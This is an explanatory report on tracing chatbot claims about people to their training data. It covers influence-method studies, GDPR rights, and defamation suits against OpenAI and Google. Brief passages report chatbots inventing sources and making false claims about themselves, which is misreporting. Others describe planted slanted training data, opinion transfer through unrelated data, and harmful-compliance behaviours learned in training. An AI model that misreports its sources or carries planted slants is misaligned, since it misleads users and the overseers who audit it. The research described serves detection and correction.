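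In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested amplification directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, raising the share of examples with one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

They trained three models on these sets, using three common methods in five sequences. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model generate several answers and rewards the better ones.

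All five training sequences exaggerated the data's imbalance on questions they covered. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for instance, a model might side with Democrats on 85% of the questions. The exaggeration was weakest in the two sequences that ended with GRPO after fine-tuning or DPO, and it was weaker when models reasoned before answering. On questions the training didn't cover, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but less far.

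The order of the training stages also matters for tracing. Further fine-tuning on a balanced set brought slanted models back to an even split, but DPO on a balanced set left them nearly as slanted as before. A developer who checked only the data from the last stage could therefore find it balanced and miss the source of the slant.

Opinions also passed between models through data that contained no opinion questions. The researchers asked "teacher" models with slanted opinions to answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, including one of school mathematics, and then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. When two teachers leaned in opposite directions, their students' opinions differed in the same direction as the teachers' did. This held for every combination of student, dataset and topic.

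This is a serious problem for tracing, because a student model's opinion may be traced to a page of arithmetic. The slanted examples would be in the teacher's training data, which might belong to another company. However, the study used survey opinions, and a judgement about one little-known auditor may not transfer from teacher to student.

### Fifty slanted examples about Joe Biden

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, planted negative opinions in a model and tested whether influence methods could find the source. They started with LIMA, a clean set of about 1,000 example instructions and responses, and added 50 slanted examples for each of two targets, Joe Biden and abortion. In one of the Biden examples, the instruction is to name two of his diplomatic initiatives. The response names two and adds that critics say they "may be more about optics than effective change".

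Training Llama-3.1-8B on the slanted data rather than the clean data raised the share of negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The researchers measured this with only ten two-choice questions per target.

They then scored every training example with their own method, f-INE, and with LESS, which averages the similarity between an example's gradient and the test questions' gradients over many checkpoints. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. f-INE also found more of the slanted examples about abortion than LESS did.

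f-INE ranked about 30 of the 50 slanted Biden examples in its top 20%, compared with 22 for LESS and ten expected by chance. But the top 20% contains more than 200 examples, so only about one in seven of f-INE's was a slanted Biden example.

The researchers also tested f-INE on small image datasets with deliberately wrong labels. It found the wrong labels about as well as TracIn and better than TRAK or ordinary influence functions.

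The Biden test didn't include BM25. A search for "Biden" would probably have found nearly all the slanted examples, because a general set of 1,000 instructions is unlikely to mention him often. This gap matters for people like Ellquist because a real corpus also contains neutral and favourable pages about a person. A harder and more useful test would mix slanted, neutral and favourable pages and check whether a method could pick out the slanted ones.

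### Why scores change between training runs

Panda and colleagues designed f-INE to deal with chance differences between training runs, such as the order of the documents. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. One of those images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

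*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found similar instability in reinforcement learning. The study trained a model three times with identical settings and tried to trace a planted behaviour to the answers the model had generated during training. After correcting for how fluent the answers were, the study could separate the relevant answers from the rest by the size of their gradients in the first run, by the direction in the second, and by either one in the third. The strength of the behaviour on 20 test prompts also varied between runs, at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

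f-INE treats influence as a statistical test. Imagine training a model many times with a document and many times without it, and recording the loss on the claim each time. The document is influential if one can easily tell from the loss whether a model trained on it. In the invented retraining example, removing Ellquist's own report raised the loss from 2.81 to 3.22. If chance alone typically shifts the loss by 0.1, the rise of 0.41 is easy to detect. If chance shifts it by 0.8, a single retraining run is weak evidence.

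The test can make two kinds of error. Let α be the share of models trained with the document that the test wrongly classifies as trained without it, and β the share of the opposite mistakes. If both sets of losses follow bell curves of the same width, the influence is:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so μ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. For Ellquist's report, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a μ of 4.1, and a threshold halfway between the curves misclassifies 2% of models. A standard deviation of 0.8 gives a μ of about 0.5, and the halfway threshold misclassifies 40%.

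An average effect would hide this difference. Panda and colleagues give the example of one document whose removal always improves accuracy by 0.1 points, and another whose removal improves it by one point in only a tenth of runs. The averages are equal, but a developer who retrained once would almost certainly see no benefit from removing the second. Describing such cases fully requires a whole curve of α against β. Panda and colleagues show mathematically that a single number is enough when training consists of many small, similar steps, because the combined result approaches a bell curve.

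Measuring μ directly would require hundreds of training runs. f-INE instead uses 100 checkpoints from one run. At each checkpoint, it compares the claim's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch of examples, once with the document in the batch and once without. This produces two sets of 100 similarities. The method tries different thresholds for telling the two sets apart and keeps the largest resulting μ. The published algorithm also trains a second model and subtracts its similarities to remove trends the two models share.

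This helps with examples whose slant is mostly in their tone. One response in the Biden data is a short story about his childhood in Scranton, which ends with a doubt about whether his memories "truly reflect the unity he often preaches". f-INE placed it in the top 10%, but LESS didn't rank it among the most influential examples. The average similarity was almost the same with and without the story, but the difference was large at a few checkpoints. Looking for such checkpoints can also cause false alarms, because f-INE keeps whichever threshold gives the strongest result.

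Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, relative to their average size. This comparison may somewhat favour f-INE, because dividing by the average makes small scores look unstable, and LESS can give scores close to zero, such as 0.04 for the childhood story. f-INE also assumes that differences between checkpoints in one run can be used to estimate differences between runs. Three runs are too few to test that assumption well.

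### Tracing 125 Wikipedia edits

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied text that real people had written to influence how readers see companies and politicians. They examined 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare. The researchers are affiliated with animal welfare organisations.

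The first test used TrackStar and Llama 3.1 8B to rank 36 edited sections against 36 other sections from the same articles. The second used MAGIC to score 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages on which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had been fine-tuned. This was repeated five times with the documents in different orders. Both tests used 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

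| Test | Share of edits in top results, animal welfare questions | Share of edits in top results, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, top 5 of 72 | 68% | 52% |
| MAGIC, top 10 of 236 | 100% in every run | 40 to 60% |

Edits made up half the documents in both tests, so a random ranking would score 50%. In all ten sets of results, MAGIC's scores also correctly ranked the effects of leaving out each of five subsets of documents. A random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching in any one set, so the scores were probably accurate for this small fine-tuning run.

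It is much less clear that the edits changed any chatbot's opinions. The MAGIC test compared passages about animal welfare with passages about unrelated subjects, so almost any animal welfare text would have scored higher. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal welfare text by other writers to tell whether these editors' wording mattered. The TrackStar comparison is fairer because both halves came from the same articles, but it had only 72 candidates.

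Both methods also measured how well the model predicted text, and the researchers say they did not test what a chatbot tells users. A model can get better at predicting a passage about caged hens without becoming more critical of the company that keeps them.

The researchers also compared the perplexity of two fine-tuned models on animal welfare text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The model trained on the edits scored 8.4, and the one trained on the unrelated passages scored 12.4. The paper's abstract calls the test text "held-out", but its methods section describes testing each model on the same two sets used for training. If the methods section is correct, the first model's lower perplexity is expected, because training on a text almost always makes a model better at predicting it.

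The researchers estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading commercial model, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. Their calculation starts from the small model's pretraining data, but they measured the effects in a fine-tuning run where the edits made up half the documents. If each section had 300 tokens and a model saw it nine times while training on 15 trillion tokens, the edits would make up about two in every 100 million tokens.

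They also argue that news stories and advocacy reports reinforce the edits by repeating the same information. The repetition may well strengthen the model's association, but it would reduce the edits' leave-one-out effects.

The ranking of edits varied between runs, but a few were in MAGIC's top ten in at least three of the five. One described a restaurant group's commitment to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's later criticism of the group's slow progress. The edits that consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, organisations and years. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank that high.

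If the same were true of people, a report that the city withdrew Ellquist's 2021 water audit could matter more than a blogger's remark that she is unreliable. But the researchers only noticed this pattern in the rankings and did not test it separately. Many of their questions were also about company policies, and specific commitments help a model answer those.

*Assert, don't describe* (2026) found almost the opposite when it measured how models reason about animal welfare after training. Evaluative and moralised descriptions shifted the models more than concrete, sensory descriptions of the same scenarios. Both results could be right, because concrete detail may help a model predict what people write about a subject, while explicit judgements change how it judges the subject. For tracing an evaluative claim, measuring how the model judges the subject is more relevant.

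### Tracing an attitude instead of a sentence

The same attitude can be worded in many ways. The method in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for documents that strengthened a trait inside the model, such as a tendency to flatter users, instead of documents that made one particular sentence more likely.

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal states, or activations, that corresponds to a trait. One way is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate the activations for texts that show the trait from those for texts that don't. Multiplying the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the strength of the trait. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (1, 2), the strength is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

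Concept Influence then replaces the query gradient in the influence formula:

score = gradient of the trait's strength · H⁻¹ · document gradient

Kowal and colleagues tested this on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained, and had another model rate the result. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full set.

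One example shows why the wording matters less. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining. Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories, which are much closer to what was wrong with the answer.

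The method could suit judgements about people, because a single direction might cover "careless", "unreliable" and faint praise. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used data from the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that shapes what the model writes, so this approach can locate at least some political attitudes. But Kowal and colleagues traced traits of the model's own character, and nobody appears to have tested the method on a model's opinion of a named person. A general direction for unreliability might retrieve documents about unreliable contractors or witnesses who have no connection to that person.

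The full method can still take Ellquist into account, because it computes the trait's strength on a prompt that names her. The faster versions lose this advantage. The fastest, Vector Filter, scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It measures the trait's strength in each training document without using a prompt, so it would produce the same list for Ellquist as for any other auditor. It also sometimes failed to find the harmful examples when they looked very different from the behaviour, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

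After searching for her name, a developer could still use Vector Filter to sort the documents that mention her by how disparaging they are. This might bring up the reworded copy of the blog post, even though it shares none of the post's key words. The sorting would find likely supporting sources, though not necessarily contributing ones.

A direction specific to Ellquist might work better. To find it, the developer could run the same sentences through the model with her name and with the names of invented auditors, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with politicians, and take the average difference in activations. But with only six documents about her, much of the difference might come from the sound or apparent nationality of her name.

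Kowal and colleagues also add up influence over groups of documents that share a theme. If the model's low opinion of Ellquist comes mainly from the tone of many articles about city officials, a theme such as "complaints about local government" would describe the source more accurately than any single document.

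## Can a trace hold anyone accountable for a claim?

Mara Ellquist could demand information from the company that built the model, sue it, or complain to a regulator. Each route has its own legal test, and none depends only on which documents led the model to make the claim.

| Who uses the trace | What they have to show | What a ranked list of documents adds |
|---|---|---|
| The person described | The company holds data about her that is inaccurate, or that it had no right to use | Pages to read, if the list comes from a search for her name |
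| A US court hearing a defamation case | The company published a false and damaging statement of fact, and was at fault | Perhaps how the model came to make the statement, but not what anyone at the company knew |
| A data protection regulator | The company broke a duty, such as the duty to answer her request | Proof that a document was in the training data, if the list comes from a text search |

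### The right to ask for a source

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving people a right to a trace. Article 15 lets a person ask a company what data it holds about her. If the company didn't collect the data from her, it must give her "any available information as to their source". Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, such as when the company used it unlawfully, but there are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

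If Ellquist lived in the EU and sent such a request, the company might hold data about her in the training text, in the model's parameters and in records of its answers. The training text is the simplest case, because it either contains the blog post or doesn't. Regulators have differed on whether the parameters contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model.

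Much also depends on the word "available". A web address saved next to the blog post is surely available. A company that kept its training text could find the post by searching for "Ellquist", but the GDPR doesn't specify whether it must do so. In a January 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice read a neighbouring part of Article 15 strictly, holding that a company must normally name the actual recipients of someone's data unless it can't identify them. If courts treated sources the same way, a name search would be a reasonable minimum. They are much less likely to demand an influence calculation over a trillion tokens.

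Another problem is that an influence ranking measures each document's effect on the model, while Article 15 concerns where the company got its data about Ellquist. The ranking could put a page about a stranger with a similar name above the blog post, even though only the blog post is a source of that data. For a summary written by a model, a useful answer would include the page it was made from, and identifying that page again requires records rather than gradients.

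The right to correction is easier to use against factual claims than against opinions. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that opinions about a person can be personal data, so the GDPR can apply to a description of Ellquist as "unreliable". But she would find it hard to prove that an opinion is inaccurate. She would have a better chance of correcting a factual claim behind it, such as a claim that the city had withdrawn one of her audits.

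### The noyb complaints

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested these rights against OpenAI. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it had no way to correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but this would also have blocked everything else about the person. noyb also complained that OpenAI's reply to the access request disclosed nothing about the data behind the answers or where it came from.

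ChatGPT may have guessed the date, in which case no document would have supported it. OpenAI could usefully have replied that the training data contained no such date, but it would have had to search the data to find out.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a child murderer. noyb pointed out that the answer got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. Searching OpenAI's data for his name could show whether these details came from text about his family or were right by chance. When the complaint was filed, ChatGPT searched the web for such questions and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

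Regulators have so far asked for much less than a trace, concentrating on correction and erasure. In April 2023 Italy's authority told OpenAI to let people have false information corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said correction was impossible for the time being. A task force of European regulators wrote in May 2024 that companies cannot cite technical impossibility to excuse breaking the GDPR. Austria's regulator passed noyb's first complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

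In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would keep the right to information about sources but let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies might try to use this ground to refuse requests from people gathering evidence for a defamation case. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

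### What regulators and the public can see

The GDPR makes the company responsible for showing that it complies, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what influenced the model. Regulators can also order the company to provide information and access to personal data. In Ellquist's case, a regulator could order a search for her name in the training text, including the post-training data and any pages the company had rewritten. The results would show whether the company had answered her request truthfully. Influence scores would matter mainly if the company admitted having the blog post but said the post had no effect.

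The public sees much less. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers must name the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large developers have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, and smaller ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

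A small blog would probably not make the list. If the blog were hosted on a big platform's domain, the summary might name the platform. But the summary doesn't list individual pages, so Ellquist would learn only that the developer could have collected the post, not whether it was in the training data.

### Three American lawsuits

American defamation law starts from the published statement and the defendant's fault. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A city auditor might well count as a public official. Ellquist would also have to answer the objection that "unreliable" is an opinion, although "known for unreliable audits" may imply facts that a court could test.

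Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzling.

The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, summarised its reasons in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. The evidence also showed that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

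A trace might have explained why ChatGPT connected Walters with the foundation. It would not have supplied the evidence his case lacked, because a connection that researchers discover afterwards doesn't show what OpenAI's staff knew when the journalist asked.

In the Delaware case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 answers from its AI products, including claims that he had been accused of rape and had shot a man over a parking space. Google doesn't contend that the claims are true. According to PPC Land, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot at the time he sued.

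In July 2026 Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss, so the case can now move to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The 22 answers all date from August to October 2025, and in the opinion Adams treats the 2023 statements by Bard, Google's older chatbot, only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the ruling could make Google liable for the Bard statements.

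James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. His amended complaint of 14 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving life without parole for several crimes, "according to Wikipedia". According to the complaint, the Wikipedia article did not say this.

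This is unusually easy to check, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. Google's system probably confused Keene with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whose confession Keene tries to get in *Black Bird*. Hall is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, and the complaint says that a later Google answer placed Keene there too. Copilot similarly seems to have confused Martin Bernklau with the defendants he wrote about. If Google's system had fetched a page about Hall, "according to Wikipedia" might have been an accurate attribution for a claim about Hall.

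Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact because of its disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

### What a complaint to the company proves

In both Google cases, much of the evidence on fault is messages to the company. Starbuck first posted about Bard's statements in December 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) says that a Google employee contacted him the same day and that he emailed her the details. His lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 answers appeared two days after the second letter. Keene says that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI.

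None of this requires a trace. A dated complaint that identifies a false statement is evidence that the company knew about it. If the company could then have stopped the statement but let it continue, that is much better evidence of recklessness than any list of training documents. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes this as one of the more promising parts of Starbuck's case. Ellquist should therefore report the question, the exact answer and the date to the company before she pays anyone to trace the answer.

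Notice alone doesn't prove Starbuck's case, though. Adams didn't know exactly what Starbuck's lawyers had written, but let the case proceed because their letters might have identified the same claims. Starbuck will eventually have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the answers, and not just somebody at Google, knew or suspected that they were false.

A trace could help when the false claim keeps changing. Keene complained in 2025 that Google had described him as a prisoner serving a life sentence. By September 2026, according to his complaint, it was calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google could say that the first complaint gave it no warning of the second claim. If its logs showed that both answers came from mixing up the same pages, Keene could argue that Google should have foreseen the second.

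A trace could also test Starbuck's most serious allegation, that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame conservatives. If someone had written training examples for that purpose, a search of the post-training data might find them, and the company's records might show who added them. Finding none wouldn't fully disprove the allegation, because a slant can also come from the answers that developers reward or from another model's output. But the search would be much better evidence than what the chatbot said about itself.

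### Causation and duplicate sources

A defamation plaintiff usually has to connect the company's statement to harm. Starbuck describes a woman who asked him whether the accusations were true after a member of her mothers' group looked him up with Google's AI. How the model learned the accusations doesn't affect the connection between the statement and the harm.

Training documents would matter more if Ellquist sued the blogger for what the model later said. She would have to connect the blog post to the model's answer, and the most obvious legal test is whether the answer would have appeared without the post, which is almost the same as a leave-one-out test. Because of the reworded copy, removing the post alone changes almost nothing, so the blogger could escape liability.

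In tort cases where two fires merged and either alone would have burned down a house, American courts have generally held that each fire was a cause, even though removing one would have changed nothing. A court could treat the post and its copy the same way. The effect of removing both would then be more relevant than two leave-one-out scores close to zero, so an expert who reported only the individual scores could seriously mislead the court.

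### Whose statement was it?

A trace can also help the company by providing evidence that someone else may be to blame. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. It is unclear how far this covers text written by a chatbot, but a company would have a better argument if it could show that its chatbot had copied an answer word for word from a blog post. Ellquist could therefore pay for a trace that ends up supporting the company's defence.

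Google made a similar argument in Germany after an AI Overview linked two Munich publishing companies to dubious business practices. The warning notice behind that claim was about a different company. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that Google relied on the protection for search engines that list other people's content. A platform generally keeps this protection unless someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that Google did not correct the answer even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter.

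Here a source helps the people described. Reading the notice was enough to show that Google's system, and not the page, made the connection to the publishers. Nobody needed an influence score. A high score for the notice would have been correct about its influence, but could still have misled a court that took the score as support for the claim.

### Asking the chatbot where it got the claim

The easiest way to look for a source is to ask the chatbot, but Starbuck's case shows that its answer can be badly wrong. Starbuck says that when he asked Bard for the sources of its claims, it listed news articles, videos, social media posts and two books, all of them invented. Some links were dead, and others led to pages that didn't contain the claims. A later answer cited a real document, the congressional report on the attack on the US Capitol, which doesn't mention him. Google's AI also credited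 a real Wall Street Journal reporter with an article that doesn't exist.

Yet Starbuck's complaint relies on other responses he received from Gemini, which stated that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he had just described as a habitual liar.

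Adams refused to reject the statements on a motion to dismiss, when Delaware judges ask only whether the allegations could be true and must resolve doubts in the plaintiff's favour. She could not rule out that Gemini tracks its users or can examine its own design, and said the parties could return to the question after discovery. Her ruling therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's account of itself is good evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that such statements are neither admissions by Google nor evidence of the facts.

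The sceptical view is much more convincing. A model's parameters don't contain a count of its users, so Gemini would have needed access to Google's records to give the correct number. The complaint also includes a counterexample, in which Bard's output stated that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to Starbuck, though he says Google had done neither.

His lawyers have better ways to look for bias. According to the complaint, Bard wrote arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to do the same for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing member of Congress. One pair of names is weak evidence, but an expert could repeat the test with hundreds of pairs. Google also lets people download versions of Gemma, the model behind many of the 22 answers, so an expert could ask one about invented conservative and progressive activists and check whether it also generates assault accusations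 against them.

### Can training make models report their sources?

Models can learn to give better accounts of their sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained models to cite documents from their training data. They built 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames. A document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin might be labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the models on the documents with these identifiers inserted, then had them practise answering questions and citing the right identifier. They tested the models with questions about documents that the practice questions had not covered.

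The researchers report that this gave reasonable citations without greatly harming the model's general ability to predict text, but the results depended heavily on the details of training. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document didn't work for documents outside the practice set, unless the model also recited the rest of the document before citing it. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, which made the model connect an identifier with facts from neighbouring documents. To prevent this, the researchers had to stop the model from using text from one document when processing another. Without such a precaution, a model could cite a page for an accusation that only appeared next to it in the training sequence.

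This test is much simpler than Ellquist's complaint. Every fact appeared in exactly one document, so only one document could be the right one to cite. Khalifa and colleagues also scored a citation by whether the document contained the fact, so a model could get credit for citing a document that hadn't taught it the claim. With a blog post, a copy and a summary in the training data, the model could easily learn the claim from one and cite another. The surnames in the identifiers also give the model a clue that arbitrary numbers would not.

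In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report that a user's suggestion, given along with the question, changed their answer. They first asked each question with the suggestion, then four times without it. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion and at most once in the four tries without it. It didn't count if the model rejected the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion.

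Nine of the eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in 1 to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of the others it correctly left out. GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and no model scored higher. Guessing would score 0.50.

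Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own answers, after correcting each answer's statement of what it relied on. The models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The method, called CREDIT, also worked for retrieved passages and the output of other tools. But in a broader test, one of the trained models was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, or about one in six. That level of accuracy is useful to a reader deciding whether to trust an answer, but the error rate is high for evidence in court.

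The corrected statements came from removing the information and asking again, and an investigator could skip the self-report and do the same. In Keene's case, if Google still has the pages its system fetched and the same version of the model, it could leave out one page at a time and repeat the question many times. It could also leave out pairs of pages, in case two contain the same error. This would directly measure the leave-one-out effect of each page and would take a few hundred answers. Testing a stored claim this way would take much more computation.

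### Traces as expert evidence

Courts may still have good reason to let experts present traces. Judges regularly hear imperfect scientific evidence, and a trace could reveal things that letters to the company would not, such as a set of slanted training examples. The other side's expert can also easily repeat a search for a name in the training text.

Influence scores are harder to defend in court. US federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested, how often it is wrong and whether it has accepted standards. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on short facts, and nobody has a reliable error rate for judgements about people. Even for facts, TrackStar's top ten results included a supporting passage only about half the time. OLMoTrace and DataDignity both warn against reading their results as proof of what caused an answer, and an opposing lawyer would quote those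 warnings.

Different methods give such different rankings that each side could hire an expert whose method favors its case, a misuse Schoenegger and Roth warn about. They suggest that a full picture may require several kinds of method, but adding methods also gives a dishonest party more results to choose from. A court could reduce this risk by requiring both sides to agree on the methods and settings before anyone sees a ranking, and to disclose every run. It could also have the experts trace some claims whose sources are already known, to get a rough error rate for that model.

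Traces can also harm people who did nothing wrong. A careless reader might take a high score for Ellquist's own report to mean that she caused the accusation herself. The official whose misconduct she exposed could use the same score to argue that her report spreads false claims and that the developer should erase it. The report would be accurate, and the score might be too, but the score doesn't measure whether the report is true or whether anyone was wrong to publish it.

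## Does finding the source help to correct the claim?

Mara Ellquist may care less about who is to blame for "known for unreliable audits" than about stopping the model from writing it. The table lists six remedies, ordered roughly by how much they depend on knowing which documents contributed to the claim. The times are estimates because developers rarely publish the actual figures.

| Remedy | What someone has to know | When users see the change |
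|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents and retraining | The contributing sources | With the next model, often months later |
| Unlearning | The claim, and ideally the text behind it | Days to weeks |
| Editing the stored fact | The claim and a replacement for it | Days to weeks |
| Adding corrective text | The claim and an accurate answer | After the next round of post-training |
| Correcting the published page | Where the page is | Days for search-based answers, the next model for stored claims |
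| Blocking the output | The name or the claim | Hours |

### Deleting documents and retraining

Deleting the documents and retraining the model without them is the most thorough remedy, because they then have no influence on the new model, but it is also by far the most expensive. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters and six trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest Olmo 3, needs roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, that takes 800,000 GPU-hours, which cost $4 million at $5 an hour. A commercial model that used a hundred times as much computation would cost $400 million to retrain. No developer will spend that on one complaint, so in practice a deletion takes effect when the developer next trains a model from scratch.

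Post-training takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining, and most experiments on deleting traced documents use it. Several study emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Louis Jaburi and others in which deleting the examples with the highest influence scores reduced the misalignment at least as much as deleting those flagged by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

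In a fuller test, some of the same researchers (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*) trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were then misaligned. The researchers deleted a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each version 12 times. Deleting a random fifth barely changed this rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

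The scores therefore contain information, but using them to delete examples barely helped. Training on 5% of the examples, even chosen at random, was enough to produce the full rate, so the remaining examples could make up for the deleted ones. Similarly, if any one of ten documents is enough to teach a model a claim, the model would still learn it after nine were deleted.

Jiao and colleagues also found that much of the bad behaviour remained after deletion. In their test with hidden unsafe conversations, they deleted the 30 training examples that each method ranked highest. The retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama still gave harmful answers to 55% of one set of test prompts after deletions based on LESS's rankings, and to 59% after deletions based on WildGuard's.

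Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a larger effect, on a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training (DPO), OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found the direction in the model's activations that separated the new answers from the earlier refusals, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference training cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut it by 84%.

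Ranking the pairs cost about $30 once the direction was available, compared with about $320 for a gradient method. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response was a refusal, so this kind of search can find training examples that encourage a model to disparage people.

But these are general habits, and nobody appears to have tested whether deleting traced documents changes a model's opinion of a named person. The closest case is the planted Joe Biden examples, which Panda and colleagues ranked but did not report deleting. Deleting the top fifth of their ranking would have left about 20 of the 50 slanted examples. In a harder case, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that a favourable slant towards a named entity could survive filters that removed every overt reference to that entity.

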